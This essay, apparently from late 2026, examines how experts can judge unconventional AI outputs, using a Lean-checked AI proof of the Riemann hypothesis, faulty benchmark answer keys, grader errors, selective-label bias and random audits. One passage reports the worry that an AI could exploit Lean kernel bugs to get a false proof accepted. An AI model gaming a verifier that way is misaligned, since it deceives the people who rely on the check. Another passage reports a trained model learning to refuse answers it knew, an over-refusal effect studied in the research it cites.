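On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. In its simplest form, the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of the number expected if each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. Alpöge published a four-page note and nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean code (IANS 2026), but no paper that a mathematician could read.

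By Aaronson's signs this looks dreadful, since it is nothing but technicalities. It also came with a way to check it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier, gives four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all of them within a day:

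1. **Does the formal statement match the theorem?** Buzzard warns that even a short statement can go wrong, for example by allowing zeros in Fermat's Last Theorem. Alpöge's code uses the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody had tailored it to this proof.
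2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement and not a lookalike?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

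The fourth question matters because Lean has had bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that some of these bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. But he points out that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

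Bayes' rule shows how much the checker's reliability matters. Suppose a mathematician gave an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis one chance in 10,000 of being correct before any check. If a wrong proof would pass one time in a million, passing raises the probability to about 99%. If the AI could get a wrong proof past the checker one time in 100, passing raises it only to about 1%. Using several separately written checkers makes the one-in-a-million rate much more realistic, because the same wrong proof would have to get past all of them.

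Once the tools existed, the check was also quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker needed 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. His log also records unfinished checks that a hasty reader could mistake for evidence of an error. Two older checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, and another hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, which passed when he raised the limit. Sutherland also specifies that the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis in Alpöge's code covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

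Other Lean files leave more for the reader to check. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" might assume that the main theorem had been checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a related problem. Three researchers showed that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. In such a case, the Lean check supports the formal theorem but not the written argument.

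Some formal statements are too long to read quickly. Stating the Hodge conjecture formally takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, the meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A computer can check a proof in such cases, but experts still have to read the long statements and definitions.

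### The human proof posted the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a very different proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the mathematician Brian Conrad had examined the proof closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before anyone announced the proof.

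The draft ran to 940 pages. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they found in it using different AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready.

Anyone who judged the two proofs by how conventional they looked would have preferred Masullo's, which had a human author, readable prose and a respected expert's encouragement. Yet at the end of that weekend, Masullo's was still the proof in doubt. We can't conclude much about human proofs in general from this case, because Masullo's was an unfinished draft that Vakil released early, and its gaps may be repairable. But the case does show how quickly people can now search for specific errors. Readers with AI tools took only hours to find problems that experts had not resolved in months.

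### Doubting its truth and doubting its value

Alpöge first said that his proof would run to more than 250,000 pages if written out. He later called that figure a joke and estimated about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Nobody has read the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

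The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that such a proof does not serve the purpose of mathematics. They think a proof should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can share its ideas and build on them, and should give each of them a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word. They admit that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. But people who understand an argument can find and discuss its mistakes, whereas a computer can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it.

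Their point about understanding is stronger than their point about trust. Anyone with a large enough computer can download Alpöge's proof and rerun the check, which brings them closer to seeing for themselves that it is correct than most mathematicians get with a very long published proof outside their specialty. But a successful check teaches them nothing about prime numbers except that the hypothesis is true.

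How much that matters depends on what people want from mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, most values its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and a formal proof provides both. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading any Lean. Aaronson says that a weaker AI result from October already implied most of the hypothesis's consequences, which makes this benefit smaller.

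In the formulas, doubts about truth lower p, whereas doubts about value lower B. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, accepts the proof and calls it amazing, but questions whether it is useful or technically innovative. Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, wrote on the day of the release that Lean certificates alone cannot be trusted and that the real test is extensive peer review. Independent checks the next day largely resolved that doubt about truth, but not her other worry about how much of the understanding will ever reach people.

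A mathematician who expects to learn nothing from an unreadable proof may reasonably decline to study it, however sure she is that it is correct. If the effort of studying it outweighs the benefit of a correct output, say by 5 units to 4, studying it is not worthwhile even if the proof is certain to be correct. But she would be wrong to cite this as a reason to disbelieve the theorem.

The value can also rise later. In October OpenAI released a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros, troublesome exceptions in number theory, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then raced to simplify it, often with AI's help, until Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had a three-page version. Aaronson expects simplifying the Riemann proof to take years.

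### When no decisive check exists

No tool like Lean can confirm an unusual treatment, business strategy or research programme. Usually the only decisive check is to try it. A randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or the usual one, can settle whether the new treatment works on average. But the trial may take years, and k then includes any harm the treatment does to participants.

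Where people can reverse a decision, a small trial is often enough. For example, an AI might suggest an odd way to run a chain of 100 shops. The change would gain 1 per shop if it works and lose 3 per shop if it doesn't, and the manager gives it a 30% chance of working. Adopting it everywhere would lose 180 on average. If she first tries it in four shops, and the trial always shows whether it works, she can extend it to the rest only if it succeeds. She then risks 12 and gains about 22 on average.

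Four shops are a small sample, though, and a bad strategy can do well for a month by chance. If 80% of good strategies and 20% of bad ones look successful in the trial, success raises the probability that the strategy is good from 30% to 63%. The manager needs 75% before she should extend the strategy to the other shops, so neither result would change her decision and the trial would waste money. If a longer trial cut the share of bad strategies that look successful to 5%, success would raise the probability to 87%. The trial would then gain about 6 on average, if the extra time cost nothing. Before paying for any check, an expert should ask which result would change her decision.

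Another approach is to test whether an output helps with questions that people can already answer. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, do this for research-level mathematics. They give a language model a problem and one proposed solution, then have it attempt closely related questions with known answers. The solution's score is the model's average success rate across those questions. They expect correct solutions to score higher because their methods carry over to the related questions, while wrong solutions mislead the model.

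In one of their examples, the correct answer to a question about a symmetrical structure is 11,504. A wrong solution starts well but then counts the wrong objects and gets 170. One of the related questions asks for the same quantity in a different structure, and a model that imitates the wrong solution would presumably miscount there too.

Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 problems by academic mathematicians, each with four correct and five incorrect AI solutions. A random pick would be correct 44% of the time. When the model GPT-OSS-120B graded the solutions directly, its top choice was correct 67.2% of the time. Scoring them by their usefulness raised that to 76.3%. The chance that a correct solution outranked an incorrect one rose from 71.4% to 79.6%. With another model, Qwen3-235B, that chance rose much less, from 69.5% to 71.4%.

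This is useful for screening but can't establish that a solution is correct, since the top choice was still wrong almost a quarter of the time even though nearly half the solutions were correct. Suppose a cutoff on such a score passed 75% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If a solution with a 6.5% chance of being correct passed, its chance would rise to about 15%, which could justify a review that was not worthwhile before. Somebody also has to supply the related questions, and Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and reference solutions. The method may undervalue a correct solution that relies on a trick specific to one problem, a particular risk with unconventional outputs.

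Experts in other fields could use the same principle. A chemist who receives a strange theory of why a catalyst works can check whether it predicts the results of experiments that her laboratory has already done but never published. If it predicts them no better than the standard theory does, she has avoided running a new experiment.

### When credible outputs outrun the reviewers

Better outputs can be harder on reviewers than bad ones because reviewers can't dismiss them quickly. By May 2026, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, and the reports were typically long and detailed. Stenberg wrote that the team could ignore them all but felt a responsibility not to. His wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

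Mathematicians have the same problem. Son and colleagues recount that Ernest Ryu and his co-author estimated that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments in their project were incorrect, and that another researcher found GPT-5 had skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in. More than a month after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, nobody had got round to systematically checking many of the Lean files against Buzzard's questions, though he had no reason to think the files would fail.

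When reviewers don't have time to check everything, it can be better to start with less credible outputs if they are quicker to check. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for checking and receives five detailed reports and 20 short claims each week. Each report takes four hours to check and has a 40% chance of being right, while each claim takes half an hour and has a 10% chance. If every correct output is worth 100, checking reports yields an average of 10 per hour and checking claims yields 20. The team therefore gains an average of 300 a week if it checks the claims first and spends the remaining ten hours on reports, compared with 200 if it starts with the reports.

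When reports are queued, an hour spent checking one is also an hour taken from another. While short claims remain, the four hours spent checking a detailed report could have earned 80 if spent on them, twice what the detailed report is worth on average. An expert with a full inbox may therefore be right to leave unread an output that she would have examined on a quiet day, though her full inbox gives her no reason to think worse of it.

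Reviewers can shift some of the work back to the sender by asking for a formal proof, or for a program that reproduces a reported security flaw. Otherwise, someone who spends only an afternoon running a system can take up a great deal of reviewers' time. People without specialist knowledge can also do some of the checking. McBurnett downloaded all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, although he says he understood none of them.

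Someone still has to read the proofs, and mathematics offers little reward for that. Chu complains that the profession has no established way to credit people for digesting and reviewing other people's work. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao proposed giving less prestige to whoever proves a result first and more to those who referee, explain and simplify it. If universities promoted people for that work, more mathematicians could spend a month on somebody else's strange proof without hurting their careers.

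## Finding out what a policy of rejection throws away

A busy reviewer may be right to leave any one odd output unread but wrong to leave them all unread. She usually rejects them based on a single estimate of how often odd outputs are correct. If that estimate is too low, she underrates all of them, and no single rejection will look like a mistake. Her errors would partly cancel out if she judged each output separately, because she would rate some too high and others too low.

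### The ceiling set by expert grading

Suppose an expert writes the answer key for a test, and 90% of her answers are right. A perfect system would score only 90%, because its correct answers to the other 10% would be marked wrong. A system that copied all her answers would score 100%.

A weaker system deserves to lose most of the marks it loses. Let p be the share of questions the system gets right and q the share the key gets right. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, the system scores p·q. The share of its "wrong" answers that are really right is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq), the formula that earlier gave the AI's share of disagreements with a doctor. With a key that is 90% right:

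| System's true accuracy | Its score | Share of its "wrong" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 13% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 99% | 89% | 91% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

An expert who rechecked the first system's answers that she had marked wrong would find that 87% of them really were wrong, and she could reasonably stop checking. But if she never checked again, she would later take a score of 89% as the work of a good system that still makes some mistakes, even though nearly all the mistakes were her own.

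Graders may also make most of their errors on hard questions, where a strong system has the most to add. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders that developers use in training. In one, an AI grader without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### Answers marked wrong that proved right

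Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Its organisers favoured questions on which AI models disagreed with the answer key, which also favours questions whose key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 submitted questions, and a model gives the true answer to 90% of them. Selecting only the questions on which the model and the key disagree will keep about 95 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of questions with a faulty key then rises from a twentieth to about a third.

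The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) were not in a good position to catch wrong answers, because they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later examined the chemistry and biology questions with human reviewers and AI. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers then did their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

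In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Subject experts judged each question and answer, and compared the official answer with repeated attempts by several AI models. Where they found a fault that seemed repairable, two separate teams proposed corrections and a further group of experts chose between them. They left 668 questions as they were, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. In one medical question, for example, the answer key named the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage causing complete paralysis of an eye-movement nerve.

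The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only items where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. Six other models gained between 30 and 40 points. Some of this gain came from repairs to the wording, which gave the models a better question to answer, rather than from correct answers that the old key had rejected. AI models also helped to find the faults and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new key towards their answers. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those scored, but its competitors' models gained about as much.

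FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check, had similar faults, although more than 60 mathematicians had helped write it. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed similar, so the errors had obscured the models' ability more than their relative order.

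The clearest count of correct answers marked wrong comes from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from three companies. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key listed a different one. The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models were right in 61. One question asked what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The key's answer was that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only what a country produces.

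However, unanimous disagreement would be a poor way to find every faulty key. An earlier expert review found 85 errors in the same questions, and the 12 models unanimously opposed the key in only 34 of them.

Disagreement with the answer key is weaker evidence of a model's error on harder tests. *From Small to Large* (2026) examines 94 medical questions for which none of 12 models gave the key's answer and at least eight agreed on another. An AI auditor found fault with the question or its key in 59 cases, and a second reviewer told to defend the key could not do so. In 45 of the 94, the reviewer's own answer matched the models'. The auditor was a language model and may share the other models' mistakes, so the researchers released the disputed questions for doctors to examine.

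Models share mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both answered a question about an image wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their errors were unrelated. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight AI answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13–22% of the time on three ordinary tests and 79% of the time on an expert-level one. Those figures depend on the answer keys being correct, so faulty keys may inflate them, but probably not by enough to account for the 79%. An expert who finds that several models agree on a different answer from hers should therefore check her own before she gives it up.

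The loss can grow if developers train a system on such verdicts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, the Colorado researchers Yue and Vance (2026) trained a small language model to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", with another AI model as the grader. The grader rejected 11 of the model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it could name before, although it still gave 94% of those correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Its accuracy and overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. According to Gupta and Joshi, random grading errors mostly just slow learning, but *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) points out that a system can learn nothing useful in a subject where the grader rejects everything. Lenient grading is also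 risky, since *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that false acceptances often do more damage in training than false rejections. The graders in these experiments were programs, but human experts who dislike one kind of answer would produce a similar pattern of marks.

### Learning only about accepted outputs

Researchers could audit these tests because someone had kept the questions and the models' answers. Most experts keep no record of the outputs they reject. *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) models this situation mathematically. A person sorting apples can tell whether one is good only by tasting it, so she discovers her mistake when she tastes a bad apple but not when she throws away a good one. Computer scientists call this one-sided feedback. For an expert, tasting an output means checking it, or relying on it and later seeing how it turns out.

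With ordinary feedback, a learner can follow her best guess every time, because she sees the outcome whether she accepts or rejects. When feedback is one-sided, she sees the outcome only if she accepts, so following her best guess can keep her from discovering a mistake. If the first three green apples are sour and she throws away all green apples from then on, she won't notice when the orchard plants a sweet green variety. To find out, she has to taste some apples that she expects to be bad. Nearly all known methods pick those apples partly at random, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents one that picks them without randomness.

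In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, described a related bias called the hot stove effect. They took the name from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. People avoid something after a bad first experience, so they never gather the evidence that would correct their opinion, whereas people who were merely lucky the first time try it again and soon find out.

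Suppose a system's odd outputs are right 30% of the time, and 1,000 experts each check three of them and give up if all three are wrong. About 343 experts will give up, believing that such outputs are almost never right. The other 657 will keep checking and eventually estimate the rate at 30%. The average estimate will then be about 20%, although every expert reported her own results accurately. Each of the 343 may have been sensible to stop, since checks take time and three failures are some evidence.

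The outputs an expert accepted are a biased sample from which to correct her estimate. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, researchers can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a jailed one would have. Two defendants who look alike on paper may also differ in something the judge noticed that led her to jail one of them. *Strategic Apple Tasting*, by Harris, Podimata and Wu, describes the same kind of feedback in hiring and in lending, where a bank never sees how a refused applicant would have repaid.

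Lakkaraju and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. The same comparison works for reviewers of AI outputs. Suppose a hospital divides 1,000 unconventional AI recommendations at random between two reviewers and later learns how the accepted ones turned out. The strict reviewer accepts 50 of her 500, and 40 prove right. The lenient one accepts 150 of his, and 70 prove right. Her record looks far better, at 80% against 47%. But if he accepts everything she would have accepted, his 100 extra acceptances included about 30 correct recommendations. If the hospital should act on any recommendation with more than a 20% chance of being right, it would do better with his standard than with hers. The comparison gives no information about the 350 recommendations he rejected.

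A correct estimate can go out of date in the same way. Suppose that 5% of a system's odd outputs were correct when an expert last checked, and that she has rejected them all since without checking. A new model then raises the share to 15%. The outputs look no different to her and her record still shows 5%, so she goes on rejecting them. The curl team kept reading AI-written security reports, so it noticed when they improved.

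### Checking a random fifty

A small random audit can break this pattern. Suppose the expert estimates that 5% of unconventional outputs are correct, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had checked 20 and found one correct. A correct output is worth ten times the effort of checking one, so she checks only if the chance of success is at least 10%. The true rate is now 15%. Without an audit, she discards about 150 correct outputs in every 1,000 and gets no evidence that her estimate is too low.

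If she instead checks 50 of them at random, she will find about 7 or 8 correct ones. Combined with her old record of 1 correct out of 20, that makes about 8.5 out of 70, or 12%. This is above the 10% she needs, so she should check the rest too.

She could be unlucky, since she has to find at least six correct outputs among the 50 for her estimate to reach 10%. The risk falls as the audit grows:

| Outputs audited | Correct ones expected | New estimate if she finds that many | Chance of reaching 10% |
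|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 3 | 10% | 60% |
| 50 | 7.5 | 12% | 78% |
| 100 | 15 | 13% | 90% |

She expects to spend 50 on the audit and find correct outputs worth 25, a net loss of 25. But if the true rate is 15%, checking the other 950 outputs gains 475. If the rate is still 5%, there is a 4% chance that a lucky sample will mislead her into checking those 950 at a loss of 475. Overall, the audit is worth doing for a single batch of 1,000 if she thinks there is at least about a one in ten chance that the rate has risen from 5% to 15%. If outputs keep arriving, a smaller chance is enough, because she can use the new estimate on later batches.

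The audit changes her mind partly because she gave her old record the weight of only 20 cases. If she had given it the weight of 500 cases, the same result would have raised her estimate to 5.9%, and she would have kept discarding everything.

### When every audited rejection was wrong

An audit may also find no correct outputs. If r is the share of rejected outputs that are correct, the chance that n random ones are all wrong is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r is 3/n. So an expert who finds that all n are wrong can be 95% confident that r is below about 3/n. With 30 rejections, that limit is about 10%, which is low enough to support the expert's rule in the example. Lowering it to 1% takes 300.

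The cases have to be independent. *VeRA* (2026) applies the same reasoning to errors in computer-generated variants of mathematics competition problems. Experts audited 209 variants and found no errors, which put the error rate below 1.4%. But many variants belonged to the same family and shared a program that computed the answer, so a fault in that program would have affected them all. Counting each of the 149 families once raised the limit to 2.0%. Similarly, an expert who audits 50 answers to essentially the same question learns much less than one who audits answers to 50 different questions.

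A more serious problem is that auditors can miss correct outputs. If they recognise only a fraction a of the correct ones, an audit of n rejections that finds none puts the rate of correct outputs below about 3/(a·n) instead of 3/n. With 100 audited rejections and auditors who recognise 40% of correct outputs, the upper bound is 7.5% instead of 3%. If the auditors have the same blind spot as the expert who rejected the outputs, and so recognise none of the correct ones, an audit of any size would find nothing.

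*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews had found errors in about 5% of a random sample of problems. The 2026 audit led to changes in 42% of the collection. The collection had grown in between, and the later auditors may have counted smaller faults, but such a large gap suggests that the first reviewers missed many errors.

An organisation can estimate what its auditors miss by planting outputs it knows are correct. For example, it could take Lean-verified proofs in an unfamiliar style, remove the Lean certificates, and mix them in with the rejected proofs. If the auditors approve 8 of 20 planted proofs, a is about 40%. In fields without proofs, it could use odd-looking predictions that later experiments confirmed but the auditors have not heard of.

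### Polanyi and the colleagues who rejected his theory

The chemist Michael Polanyi had a theory rejected in this way and defended the scientists who rejected it. During the First World War he published a theory of adsorption, in which gases stick to solids. He proposed that a solid attracts gas molecules over some distance and packs them into several layers. Most scientists came to prefer Irving Langmuir's theory of a single layer. They also thought that the attraction had to be electrical, in which case the first layer would shield the others from it. Polanyi presented his theory in Berlin to an audience that included Fritz Haber and Albert Einstein, who concluded that he had ignored what was known about the structure of matter. By his own account, his career barely survived.

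In 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain forces between molecules that behaved as Polanyi's theory required. Most chemists kept ignoring the theory for about two more decades. Polanyi did not teach it to his students at Manchester because he did not want to press on them a view the rest of the profession rejected.

Yet in a 1963 article in *Science*, "The Potential Theory of Adsorption", he denied that his colleagues could have avoided the mistake. He argued that scientists need a shared view of how nature works and have to presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even when they can't say what is wrong with it. Most such evidence turns out to be mistaken, and a profession that stopped to examine every challenge would never get its work done. He accepted that this practice would sometimes suppress a correct theory.

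His defence is strong for the first rejection. Haber and Einstein had a specific objection, based on the best physics of the time, that would have defeated most theories it applied to. His defence is much weaker for the years after 1930, when chemists still rejected the theory even though London had answered the objection. They could have reconsidered it without presuming that Polanyi was right, because their reason for thinking him wrong no longer held. An expert who writes down her reason for rejecting an AI output can return to the output if that reason stops holding.

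### Kitcher's division of labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community often does better if some of its members pursue the less promising of two rival methods, because an extra person adds little to a method that many already pursue.

Suppose 30 researchers want to solve a problem. They all agree that the conventional approach has an 80% chance of being right and an AI's odd suggestion has a 10% chance. If an approach is right, each person working on it has a 30% chance of finding the solution.

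| Researchers on the odd approach | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 12 | 90% |
| 30 | 10% |

The best division assigns 12 of the 30 people to an approach that all 30 consider probably wrong, and assigning five gives most of the benefit. But each person has a 24% chance of finding a solution with the conventional approach and only a 3% chance with the unconventional one, so if everyone picks the approach with the better odds, nobody tries the unconventional one.

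Kitcher noticed that ambition can help. If only one person gets the credit for a solution, a researcher has about a 2.7% chance of getting it on the crowded side and a 3% chance working alone on the odd approach, so somebody will switch. But in this example a second person would gain nothing by following, and ambition alone leaves the community's chance of a solution at 83%. To get closer to 90%, a university or funder would have to pay a few more people to work on an approach they doubt.

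Polanyi's and Kitcher's views are largely compatible, because Polanyi defended a presumption about what scientists should believe and teach, while Kitcher addressed what they should work on. All 30 researchers can keep their 10% estimate, and a textbook can still present the conventional view, while five of them test the alternative. An expert can therefore be as skeptical as the evidence warrants while others in the field explore odd ideas.

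This works only if the majority lets the others work and listens to what they find. Five researchers with no funding and no journal willing to print their results don't make a solution more likely. If they succeed but nobody reads their work, the field is in the same position as chemistry in the 1930s.

Odd AI outputs have a further disadvantage because, once an expert deletes one, often nobody has a reason to bring it up again. Polanyi, by contrast, could still argue for his theory half a century later.

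### When every evaluator applies the same rule

An open field also needs evaluators who differ in how they judge. Suppose each of five evaluators rejects 60% of correct unconventional outputs and 90% of wrong ones, and an output survives if at least one evaluator wants to look further. If they judge independently, all five will reject a correct output only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If they all apply the same rule, they will reject the same outputs, and the figure will stay at 60%.

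Independent evaluators also let more wrong outputs through. Of 100 outputs, 10 of them correct, evaluators who share a rule would pass 4 correct and 9 wrong ones, while independent evaluators would pass about 9 correct and 37 wrong. The field would gain five correct outputs but have to check 33 more in total. This is worthwhile if a correct output is worth more than the effort of about six or seven checks, but not if people would rely on the outputs that pass without checking them.

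Adding evaluators does not guarantee different judgments. When Yue and Vance replaced their single AI grader with a majority vote of five, the vote still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former capitals, and the two models they trained on the vote refused 85% and 95% of such capitals. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI graders together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If journals all screened submissions with the same AI model, their decisions would overlap almost completely.

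Shared rules damage the division of labour in the same way. If every funder requires at least a 50% chance of success, the odd approach in a case like Kitcher's gets no researchers, although each funder could defend its decision. To avoid this, a funder could reserve a few grants for a lottery among the proposals its panel rejected, and publish how the funded projects turn out. Ideas that no reviewer likes would then have some chance of being tried, and the panel would have a record of its false rejections.
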